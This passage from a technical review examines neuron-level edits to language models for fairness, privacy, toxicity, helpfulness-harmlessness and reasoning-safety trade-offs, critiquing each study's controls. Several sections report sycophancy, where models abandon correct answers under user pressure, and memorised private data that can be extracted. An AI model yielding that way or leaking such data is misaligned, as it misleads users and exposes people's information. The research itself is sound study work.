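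These results show that improving privacy need not make a model less fair. They do not contradict those of Qian and colleagues, who trained models to answer privacy questions well rather than to forget anything. In the same experiments, a form of safety training called continuous adversarial training (CAT) harmed fairness much more consistently. CAT trains a model to withstand small malicious changes to its internal inputs, and it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 combinations.

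## Causal tests of whether conflicting behaviours share neurons

SPIN is based on its designers' suspicion that units shared by fairness and privacy make the two behaviours conflict. An overlap between two rankings cannot establish this, because the shared units might push both behaviours the same way, or the conflict might arise elsewhere in the model. Several teams have tested the idea more directly by changing neurons and measuring both behaviours, but none tested SPIN's own weights.

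### Side effects in 32 defended models

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng and colleagues examined 32 models, each with a defence against one kind of risk (safety, fairness or privacy). The team built 18 of the models, and other researchers had released the other 14. The team tested each model for the two kinds of risk that its defence did not target. They excluded comparisons in which the risk started near zero and hardly changed, which left 166. The untargeted risk changed significantly in 128 of these (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45.

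So side effects are common, but many are small. The significance test compared five runs of each model that differed only in the random choices made while generating text, so it could detect very small changes. In one statistically significant case, a fairness risk score fell from 0.590 to 0.579.

### Pushing shared neurons up and down

The team chose seven cases to look for a cause inside the models. The defence had clearly raised another risk in four, raised it slightly in one and lowered it in two. For each case, they used integrated gradients to rank neurons in the undefended model for each of the two risks, then took the neurons on both lists. The overlaps were far larger than chance would produce. In Llama-3.2-1B, lists of 787 and 2,229 neurons had 347 in common, whereas random lists of those lengths would share about 13.

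The team then tested every shared neuron separately. They raised its activation by a fixed amount, scaled to the neuron's typical activation, and lowered it by the same amount. Each time they measured P, the probability of the token that signals the risk. This gives two differences:

Δ(+) = P(raised) − P(unchanged)

Δ(−) = P(unchanged) − P(lowered)

A neuron received a direction only if both differences were statistically significant and had the same sign. Suppose P is 0.40 normally, 0.43 with the neuron raised and 0.38 with it lowered. The differences are +0.03 and +0.02, so the neuron increases the risk. If lowering the neuron also gave 0.43, the second difference would be −0.03 and the neuron would get no direction.

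Meng and colleagues call a neuron conflict-entangled if raising it increases one risk and reduces the other, and same-effect if raising it moves both risks the same way. The table gives the counts of each type and the results of a second experiment, described below. Unbias is a fairness defence that makes a model unlearn stereotypes. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is used here to train a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

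| Model and defence | Effect on another risk | Shared neurons | Conflict-entangled | Same-effect | Change undone by restoring neurons | Change undone by random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgement worse | 132 | 52 | 58 | 30.5% | −0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse worse | 281 | 83 | 133 | 94.8% | −3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgement worse | 467 | 82 | 132 | 21.5% | 0.9% |
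| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy judgement worse | 471 | 165 | 146 | 83.9% | −0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Recognising stereotypes slightly worse | 467 | 82 | 132 | 49.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Agreement with stereotypes better | 347 | 30 | 296 | 27.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | Agreement with stereotypes better | 472 | 185 | 192 | 37.7% | 1.0% |

The intersection of two lists therefore includes many neurons on which the two risks do not conflict. The most uneven case has 296 same-effect neurons and 30 conflict-entangled ones. The defence lowered both risks in that case, so a majority of same-effect neurons is expected. But same-effect neurons also outnumbered conflict-entangled ones in four of the five cases where the other risk rose.

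The two rows for Llama-3.1-8B have identical counts, apparently because they use the same neurons. Both rows concern fairness and privacy, and their neuron lists come from the model before any defence was applied.

### Restoring and freezing the neurons

The counts do not show whether these neurons produced the side effects. Meng and colleagues therefore ran the defended models again and, at the last token of the prompt, gave the selected neurons the activations they had in the undefended model. They restored the conflict-entangled neurons where the other risk had risen and the same-effect neurons where it had fallen. If P_B, P_D and P_R are the probabilities of the risk token in the undefended, defended and restored models, the share of the change that restoration undoes is

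recovery = (P_D − P_R) / (P_D − P_B)

In the first row of the table, Unbias raised the probability from 0.142 to 0.552. Restoring 52 neurons lowered it to 0.427, a recovery of 30.5%. Across the five cases with a raised risk, recovery ranged from 21.5% to 94.8%. Each case had 200 random sets of neurons as controls, matched on layer and typical activation. Restoring these recovered almost nothing in the five cases. In one of the two other cases, it recovered 9.0%, which was not significantly different from the recovery with the selected neurons.

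This is good evidence that the selected neurons cause part of the side effect. It is weaker evidence that it matters whether the two risks share those neurons, because the random controls came from neurons unrelated to either risk. The team did not try restoring neurons that affect only the risk that rose, which might have reversed just as much of the side effect. Their explanation does fit their finding that defences had shifted conflict-entangled neurons 1.14 to 2.19 times as much as same-effect neurons in the four clear conflicts, and somewhat less than same-effect neurons in the two cases where both risks fell.

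The risk token is also an imperfect measure. On Gemma-2-2B, Unbias raised the token's probability from 0.04 to 0.38, but the risk score on the actual privacy test rose only from 0.319 to 0.377.

In a further experiment, which used the full tests, the team repeated the defence training with the weights of the conflict-entangled neurons frozen, and continued until the defence met its original target. This is training rather than neuron editing, but it tests the same hypothesis. NPO had raised the misuse score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.371 to 0.502. With 83 neurons frozen, the score reached only 0.419, so freezing prevented 63% of the rise. Across the five cases the figure ranged from 35% to 196%, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within 0.7 points of the undefended model.

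The 196% comes from Gemma-2-2B, where freezing 165 of roughly 240,000 neurons left the privacy risk well below its starting point. Blocking a harmful change in those neurons could not by itself push the risk below where it started. Either the rest of the training lowered the risk, or training runs vary this much. Freezing random neurons would have helped to distinguish these two explanations, but the team reports no such control.

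### What removal does to a conflict-entangled neuron

Meng and colleagues restored or protected these neurons rather than removing them. There is reason to expect removal to work less well, because it can reduce one risk while increasing the other. Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation raises the fairness risk by 2 points and lowers the privacy risk by 1. If the activation is 1.5 on both kinds of question, setting it to zero lowers the fairness risk by 3 points but raises the privacy risk by 1.5.

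An exception occurs if the neuron's activation is negative on privacy questions. If it is −1.5, for example, setting it to zero raises it by 1.5, which lowers the privacy risk as well. This may happen because gated neurons can have negative activations, but a researcher would have to check the activations on both kinds of question to know.

SPIN improved fairness and privacy together, so the weights it removed were probably not ones that helped one behaviour and harmed the other. Its signed score also suggests this, because it favours weights whose removal should make good answers more likely. SPIN may work because it finds weights that harm both behaviours, which would not require the two to conflict.

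### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers have observed that training a model to be harmless can make it less helpful. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one version of Llama2-7b to prefer harmless answers and another to prefer helpful ones, and did the same with Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b. The training only rescaled activations, so each neuron kept its original input and output weights. About 15,000 neurons were among the most changed in both versions.

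The team then ran the two versions side by side and, for every new token, copied the activations of the shared neurons from one version into the other. Copying from the helpful Llama2-7b into the harmless one made the harmless version's answers more helpful (by 9.3 points on an automatic scale) and more harmful (by 9.7 points on another). Copying in the opposite direction made the helpful version's answers less harmful by 12.9 points and less helpful by 3.5. Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b changed in the same directions.

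Chen and colleagues conclude that the two goals require different activations in the same neurons. If so, zeroing the neurons would serve neither goal. However, the 15,000 shared neurons are about three quarters of the 20,000 that the team selected for each goal. Because these are among the neurons that training changed most, copying so many of them should transfer much of the behaviour, whether or not the goals share them. A comparison with unshared neurons would have tested the conclusion better.

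Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, made that comparison. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a chat model. The team trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both at once, starting from six small models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. On a test of scoring refusals of dangerous requests above other answers, the models trained only for harmlessness were right 95.8% of the time, and those trained for both goals 41.6%.

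For each goal, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and raised accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 1 point. They infer that these neurons promote harmlessness and reduce helpfulness.

The individual tasks suggest a duller explanation. In most of them the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

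| Task for the harmlessness models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 71.9% |
| Prefer answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Prefer the more helpful answer (AlpacaEval, easy) | 17.8% | 35.4% |
| Resist answers to a similar but different instruction (LLMBar) | 74.3% | 62.3% |

High scores fell towards 50% and low scores rose towards it, as we would expect if the ablation had simply damaged the models. The team also found that reward scores moved closer to zero, which fits this explanation. Zeroing the most active tenth of a network's neurons is a drastic edit.

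The most relevant experiment for SPIN used the mixed models. About 50% of the neurons on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness list were on both. For random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer, the overlap was 30%, so much of the 50% arises because the neurons on both lists are concentrated in the same layers. The team then removed each group of neurons in turn.

| Neurons removed from the mixed models | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
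|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

Removing the shared neurons made both behaviours worse. Under the team's definition of overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others. Its size may explain some of the difference in results, but hardly all of it. The result counts against removing shared neurons as a general remedy. It does not refute SPIN, which zeroes at most a few thousand individual weights and keeps those that matter most for general text.

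Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. So the shared neurons seem to hold conflicting information about harmlessness, but the evidence that they do so for helpfulness is weak.

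Reasoning and safety may also share neurons. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems and found that harmful responses became more common, by about 5 percentage points on average for the GSM8k problems. A control in which the models only copied text from the same problems caused almost no change. The team attributes the effect to neurons that serve both reasoning and safety. According to *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), deactivating those neurons made models less safe and worse at reasoning, so editing them to suppress one behaviour would also harm the other.

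That paper also measured how far the two goals oppose each other in the residual stream by comparing the direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning with the direction that separates refusing from complying. The cosine between them was consistently negative, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. A step towards better reasoning therefore moves the model back along the safety direction by only about 13% of the step's length. Most of the change that reasoning training causes is not along the safety direction, so an edit could change one behaviour with little effect on the other.

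### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A model that gives up a correct answer because the user objects is sycophantic, but a model should change a wrong answer when given good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After the model answered a question, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a note with evidence for the right answer.

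The team used DPO to train the models to resist pressure, and tested them on four sets of questions. Yielding fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking set. Yielding fell by 32.9 points, but the model became 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading the evidence. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things, the same model yielded 41.9 points less and updated 9.6 points more, so suppressing sycophancy doesn't always impair updating.

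Ma and colleagues used attribution patching to test whether the behaviours share neurons. They scored each neuron by how much its response to the user's second message shifted the model between the right and the wrong answer. The top 50 neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and question set. Random lists would overlap by less than 0.03%.

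Part of this overlap may come from how the team computed the scores. Both scores compare a conversation that has a second message to one that doesn't, and both use the same gap between the right and the wrong answer. Any neuron that responds to a second message, or helps choose between two answers, will tend to score highly on both. A neutral second message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would be a better baseline.

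Ma and colleagues copied activations from the conversation with pressure into the one without, and did the same for evidence. On PopQA, copying the top 5,000 units recovered 63% to 85% of the shift towards the new answer, while copying random units recovered almost nothing. This confirms that the units listed for each behaviour matter for that behaviour. As the team acknowledges, it does not test their account of a mechanism shared by the two behaviours, and they did not ablate the shared neurons.

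If shared neurons caused the trade-off, models with more overlap should have more trouble improving both behaviours. The team also trained each model on both goals at once, which allows a rough check of this.

| Model | Overlap of the top 50 neurons, average of four question sets | Question sets with a trade-off after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 84% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 1 of 4 |
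| Llama-3.2-3B | 73% | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 3 of 4 |

The results do not support the paper's suggestion that weaker overlap makes the trade-off easier to avoid. They show the opposite pattern, but four models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and Qwen3-8B had less to gain because it already rarely yielded.

Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours with steering. They computed one direction for yielding and one for updating, then subtracted from each its component along the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, compared with 5 of 36 before the subtraction. The effects were small. Among the best settings, the largest drop in yielding was 10.3 percentage points on Gemma-3-4B, or 4 of 39 answers, and that setting did not use the subtraction.

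These results also depend on how researchers define sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a false claim, genuine agreement and flattery as separate behaviours, and counts a case only if the model demonstrably knows the right answer. Ma and colleagues require only that the first answer is correct. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to abandon a guess when someone disagrees. The neurons for yielding and updating would then overlap partly because some cases counted as yielding are actually updating.

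### Defences applied one after another

A conflict can also depend on the order of training. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues tested 144 combinations of two defences, including the 24 fairness-then-privacy combinations described earlier. In 57 of the 144, the second defence reduced its own target risk but undid some of the first defence's protection. Of these 57, 30 began with fairness (out of 48 that did so), 18 with safety and 9 with privacy. On Llama-3.2-1B, the privacy method RMU undid 31% of the safety gain from an earlier round of DPO. In the reverse order, DPO slightly strengthened the privacy protection. If this difference is more than noise between single training runs, the two behaviours' overlap in the original model cannot explain it, because that overlap is the same whichever defence comes first.

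The team looked for an explanation in directions of the residual stream, not in neurons. For safety, for instance, they took the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. If the first defence moves the representation of an input by a along such a direction and the second moves it by b, their measure of compatibility is

C = Σ a b / Σ a²

where the sums run over inputs and over the layers that matter for both defences. If the first defence moves every representation by −2 and the second by +1, C is −0.5, meaning that the second has reversed half of the first one's movement.

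The team computed C for 11 selected cases. It was negative in all eight where the first protection weakened and positive in the other three, but its size was a poor predictor of how much protection was lost. Gemma-2-2B lost 70% of the earlier gain with a C of −0.05, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 5% with a C of −1.32.

One case is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that conflicts come from shared units. On Qwen2.5-7B, the layers that supported Unbias did not overlap with those that supported CAT, the adversarial safety training, so a search for layers important to both defences would have found nothing to edit. CAT still undid 53% of the fairness gain, with C at −2.2 in the layers that supported Unbias. When the team repeated the CAT training with a penalty for reversing the earlier movement, CAT no longer reduced the fairness gain and worked as well as before.

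## Experiments that damp or remove neurons: toxicity, social bias and private data

SPIN is designed to improve two behaviours at once. Many researchers who damp or remove neurons have the simpler aim of weakening one unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, social bias or the leaking of private data, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

### Damping toxic language with AurA

AurA, from 2024, damps each unit according to its AUROC as a detector of toxic sentences. For a unit with an AUROC of 0.8, the damping factor is

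1 − 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4

so the unit keeps 40% of its response. At an AUROC of 0.6 it would keep 80%, and at 0.51 it would keep 98%.

This rule removes the need to choose how many units to edit. If a researcher zeroes the top 2,000 units, the last one on the list is silenced while the next, which may be almost identical, is left unchanged. AurA's edit fades out as a unit's AUROC approaches 0.5. Some irrelevant units will score above 0.5 by chance, but this does little harm. With AurA's 2,500 sentences, the standard error of an irrelevant unit's AUROC is about 0.014, and a unit that far above 0.5 keeps 97% of its response.

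Suau and colleagues compared several rules on MPT-7B, which has 655,360 candidate units, counting both the neurons and the output coordinates of each feed-forward layer. Zeroing every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity from 5.98 to over 1,000, and so did damping them all by the same factor. AurA edited the same units but raised perplexity by only 0.34, and it cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8. When the team searched for the best number of units and the best single damping factor, they cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. AurA therefore doesn't reduce toxicity the most, but it has the advantage of needing no search.

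To measure toxicity, the team had each model continue 5,000 sentence openings 25 times each. The score is the fraction of openings for which a classifier marked at least one continuation as toxic. In the table, "zeroing" means setting the top-ranked units to zero. The team chose the number of units separately for each model to give the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, AurA | Toxicity, zeroing | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, AurA | Perplexity, zeroing |
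|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.389 | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.341 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

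AurA reduced toxicity in all seven models, but zeroing worked better on Llama 2 and Mistral, the two with gated feed-forward layers, which many current models also use. Suau and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible. One possible reason is that AurA damps a neuron's gate row and up row separately, and the two reductions compound. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, halving both the gate input and the up value of neuron 2 would lower its activation from 1.46 to 0.31, about a fifth of the original.

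The average score on five question-answering and common-sense benchmarks changed little, from a loss of 2.4 points for Falcon-7B to a gain of 0.2 for Llama 2. Some individual scores changed more. Falcon-7B fell from 38.2% to 22.7% on TriviaQA but rose from 34.3% to 39.7% on TruthfulQA. Part of the TriviaQA loss comes from the scoring, which accepts "Baltimore" but not "The Orioles come from Baltimore". When the team also accepted longer answers that contained the original model's answer, the loss shrank from 15.5 points to about 9.

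In human ratings, AurA reduced coherence as well as toxicity. Suau and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations, one from the original model and one from the edited model. The raters found AurA's text less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 14%. They found the original more coherent in 32% and AurA's text more coherent in 14%. On Llama 2, the original was more coherent in 50% and AurA's text in 7%.

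The edit also has to work when users ask for toxic text. Suau and colleagues gave Falcon-7B-instruct 12 hostile instructions, which raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average, and AurA then roughly halved it. When the instruction was to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person, AurA reduced toxicity only from 0.767 to 0.697. They point out that the toxic sentences used to find the units may not cover ideas such as foolishness.

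### Editing attention heads

Researchers can intervene in attention layers as well as feed-forward layers. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head outputs its own vector. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edited between 5 and 36 of the roughly 1,000 heads in each of Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B.

They wanted heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that the text would be toxic with a certain feature present and non-toxic without it. Nobody can observe both versions of the same event, so the team estimated a lower bound. They fitted a linear model that predicts whether text i is toxic from the head's output and from a summary of all the heads' outputs. If s_i is the head's contribution to the prediction and t_i is the summary's, both measured from their averages, the head's score is proportional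 to

Σ (s_i² + 2 s_i t_i)

A head scores highly if its output accounts for much of the difference between toxic and non-toxic texts, especially when the summary points in the same direction. Like AUROC, this score measures association, and it can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about what the summary captures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and test the selected heads with interventions.

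The main edit steers a head rather than damping it, shifting its output by a multiple of the average difference between its outputs on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. On ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, the edit lowered Llama-3-8B's toxicity score from 0.475 to 0.364. An earlier method that picks heads by how accurately they detect toxicity lowered it to 0.379. The gap between the two methods was largest on Qwen-7B, where the new method scored 0.381, the earlier one 0.435 and the unedited model 0.456.

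Perplexity and fluency ratings changed only moderately, but the edit made the models worse at arithmetic. At the settings used for the main results, accuracy on GSM8k problems fell from 51.4% to 46.7% on Llama-3-8B, from 75.0% to 71.5% on Qwen-7B, from 64.3% to 59.7% on Mistral-7B and from 46.0% to 40.5% on Vicuna-7B. It is unclear whether the approach works on larger models. On Vicuna-13B, four settings of head steering gave toxicity scores between 0.204 and 0.215, compared with 0.213 for the unedited model.

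### Why removing "bias neurons" can increase bias

To find neurons that react to a person's demographic group, *Fairness Pruning* uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. A neuron's score is the average over all pairs of

|mean activation on the first prompt − mean activation on the second prompt|

The English dataset has 70 pairs covering age, gender, appearance, race and religion. The researchers zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish.

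Because the score takes an absolute value, it measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the group but not whether that reaction makes a negative judgement more or less likely. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 2 when the applicant is Muslim and 1 when the applicant is Christian. Each unit of A's activation makes a negative judgement 1 point more likely, and each unit of B's makes it 1 point less likely. Both neurons get a score of 1. Their effects cancel out in the unedited model, so it treats both applicants alike. Zeroing B leaves a 1-point bias against the Muslim applicant, zeroing A leaves a 1-point bias in the Muslim applicant's favour, and zeroing both changes nothing.

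To fix this, the researchers propose a signed score, using pairs in which one prompt is known to bring out the biased response. That would not be enough in this example, because A and B react in the same direction. A researcher also has to know how each neuron affects the answer, and could measure this with a gradient or the structural coupling from perturbation probing.

The experiments produced just such mixed effects. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that the text does not say. In the others, the text gives the answer. A positive bias score means that the model leans towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that it leans the other way. These are the scores for religion in English:

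| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias score, ambiguous questions | Bias score, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, removing five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions from 5.33% to 3.67% but increased it on clear ones. Removing 40 increased bias on both. Some of these changes may be noise. If the test had 600 ambiguous questions, which is consistent with the scores, five answers switching from the stereotyped option to the opposite one would account for the reduction. Removing 20 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B had a larger effect, but it also changed the sign of the score on clear questions.

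Generated text showed the same inconsistency. Zeroing the same five "race" neurons in Llama-3.2-1B turned a police officer's threat to shoot a Black man into a request to search him, but in another story it made the neighbours start to hate a Latino family. The effects can spread to other groups. Zeroing five "age" neurons in Salamandra-2B moved the model's religion score on ambiguous Spanish questions from −9.72% to −14.81%.

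The paper's figure of 99.49% for retained general capability, mentioned earlier, is an average over four edits of Llama-3.2-1B that removed 5 or 20 neurons, although the abstract links it to the removal of up to 40. The researchers did not run capability tests on any 40-neuron edit, or on the 20-neuron edit that had the largest effect on bias. A percentage of the original score also makes the loss look smaller when the original score is close to chance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the worst edit kept 97.9% of an accuracy of 37.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model lost 0.8 of the 12.2 points it had above chance, or about 6%.

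### Masking neurons only when needed

The reversible mask in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* changes as the conversation goes on. The researchers had a language model rate the bias of each response, then used integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible. They kept separate scores for neurons that matter in the current turn and neurons whose influence carries over from earlier turns. During generation, they multiply the selected neurons' activations by

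g = σ(S + 0.8 C)

where S is the bias in the current turn and C measures how far bias has persisted from earlier turns.

As printed, this formula gives a factor of 0.5 when S and C are both 0 and 0.86 when both are 1, so the mask suppresses the neurons less when there is more bias. The appendix describes the opposite, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign. Even with the sign corrected, the factor is 0.5 when there is no bias, so the neurons recover fully only if a threshold switches the mask off, and the appendix mentions such thresholds. It also states that the judge model does not run during normal use, so it is unclear how the system obtains S for a new conversation.

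The team reports that the mask lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's bias score on BBQ questions about religion from 53.1% to 21.2%, compared with 32.7% when the neurons were permanently removed. But permanent removal did better on gender (21.5% against 26.4%), and the mask raised Mistral's bias from 22.5% to 29.4% in one of six types of multi-turn conversation. On the larger Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct, age bias fell from 38.3% to 23.4% and gender bias fell from 33.0% to 26.4%.

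The best argument for masking neurons temporarily is that removing them permanently made the model's answers worse. The model scored 0.93 for knowledge and 0.90 for coherence with the mask, but only 0.61 and 0.65 with permanent removal, which also led to shorter, less relevant answers even to neutral questions. The team used its own evaluation to score the responses, so standard capability tests would be a useful addition.

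### Private data and the privacy seesaw

Language models memorise parts of their training text, so someone who types the beginning of an old email may get back a real phone number. Unlike SPIN, privacy-neuron editing is meant to stop the model from reproducing such data.

*DEPN* (2023) was an early method of this kind. It scores each neuron by its contribution to a piece of private text. To protect many pieces at once, it sets to zero the neurons that are among the highest-scoring for the most pieces. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023), a survey, this cut the leakage risk of BERT-base, a small model from 2018, by almost 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Differentially private fine-tuning, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, still leaked less. Editing more neurons allowed DEPN to erase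 more data, but it significantly reduced the model's performance and made the privacy protection less effective. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also deactivated neurons, but used a learned method to find them.

In *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that protecting some private records can make others easier to extract, an effect they call the privacy seesaw.

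Removing a neuron to protect one person's data could expose another's. Suppose one neuron raises the score of Ann's phone number by 2 points after Ann's name, and lowers the score of Bob's number by 1 point after Bob's name. A method that selects neurons using only Ann's record would choose this one. Zeroing it would make the model less likely to reveal Ann's number but more likely to reveal Bob's. The edit would still pass a test that used only Ann's record.

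Wu and colleagues identified two main causes of the seesaw effect: the amount of private data targeted and the number of neurons edited. Their method, APNEAP, addresses the first by adding synthetic private data, so that the choice of neurons depends less on a few records. It addresses the second with activation patching, which gives the selected neurons different activations instead of setting them to zero. They report that this reduces the seesaw effect and protects privacy more reliably than earlier methods.

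It is less clear that the particular replacement matters. *SEA privacy* (2025), a student project at Yale, tested APNEAP on GPT-Neo-1.3B using Enron emails. Its measures included mean reciprocal rank, which scores a private item 1 if it is the model's top guess, ½ if it is the second, and so on. APNEAP lowered this measure by 43.2% and raised perplexity by 5.2%. Steering with random noise lowered the measure by 42.9%. The students suggest that finding the right neurons matters more than choosing the right direction. For the result to support this, the same noise would need to have much less effect when added to other neurons. A third method, which edits the spectrum of the activations, lowered the measure by 65.6% but raised perplexity by 37.5%.

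More recent work has moved away from zeroing whole neurons. In *Patch*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) look for the circuits (connected groups of components) that cause leaks and edit those. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* argues that the activation controls only whether a neuron is active, while its output vector can hold several features. Its method therefore changes only the output vector, and as little as possible, so that the neuron promotes a continuation other than the memorised one. *Neural Gate* (2026) uses gradients to update the weights of privacy-related neurons in models that process images and text, so it is not training-free. Its dataset pairs each privacy question with a harmless one that differs by a single word, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by refusing every similar question.

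### What makes some of these experiments more convincing

A model that can no longer write coherently can still get a very low toxicity score. When Wang and colleagues steered 72 attention heads of Llama-3-8B at double the usual strength, the toxicity score fell to 0.011, but fluency fell to 0.45 out of 2, where 0 means gibberish. A low toxicity score is therefore convincing only if the edited model still writes well and does well on unrelated tasks.

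Making the same kind of edit to randomly chosen units helps to rule out general damage as the cause of an edit's effect. Suau and colleagues damped random units in MPT-7B, which made perplexity worse but left toxicity almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues steered random heads in Llama-3-8B with vectors computed from similar examples, and toxicity fell by only 2.1%, compared with 30.9% for the selected heads. They also zeroed the outputs of the top 36 heads without steering, which cut toxicity by 16.4% and left perplexity near its original level. *Fairness Pruning* does not include a comparison with random neurons, so it cannot show how much its bias scores would change after an arbitrary small edit.

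Damping random units as a control does not rule out the possibility that AurA mainly changes the model's style. The toxic comments it uses probably differ from the others in style as well as content, so the edited model may simply sound more like an encyclopedia. For example, when told not to say anything nice, the original Falcon-7B-instruct called giraffes ugly and stupid, while the edited version described them as large mammals found in Africa. A stricter control would damp units that distinguish casual from formal writing in non-toxic text.

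The results also depend on who or what judged the outputs. Suau and colleagues used a classifier trained on comments from the same Jigsaw collection that supplied the sentences for finding the units, so their independent human ratings are important support. Wang and colleagues also ran a blind human evaluation, but the two raters had co-written the paper and saw only 60 outputs per method. The fall in their toxicity rating from 0.240 to 0.184 amounts to about three outputs. The team that developed the conversation-dependent mask used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the main judge both to find biased neurons and to measure the improvement. Two human annotators checked 20% of the data and largely agreed with each other, which makes the labels more credible but does not replace a separate judge for the full test.

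For private data, the most informative test is whether records that the edit did not target become easier to extract. If they do, the edit has moved the risk from some people to others, even if it protects the targeted records well.

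## Experiments that amplify or shift neurons: sycophancy, financial advice and task accuracy

Amplifying a neuron, or adding a constant to its activation, can push a model beyond its normal range, whereas switching the neuron off can remove only what it already contributes. Researchers have tried such edits to increase a behaviour, such as correcting a user's mistakes, or to shift a model's default opinion.

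### Giving way under pressure and correcting false claims

Liu and colleagues looked for sycophancy neurons with perturbation probing, which ranks each neuron by its direct effect on the output multiplied by its change between paired prompts. They measured the behaviour as the model's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes" when the user states something false.

The experiments tested the neurons in two situations. In the first, the model answers a question correctly, and the user then asks "Are you sure?" and suggests a wrong answer. Unedited Qwen3.5-2B abandoned its correct answer on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). With 20 neurons removed, it did so on none, although with only 30 questions the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons lowered the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

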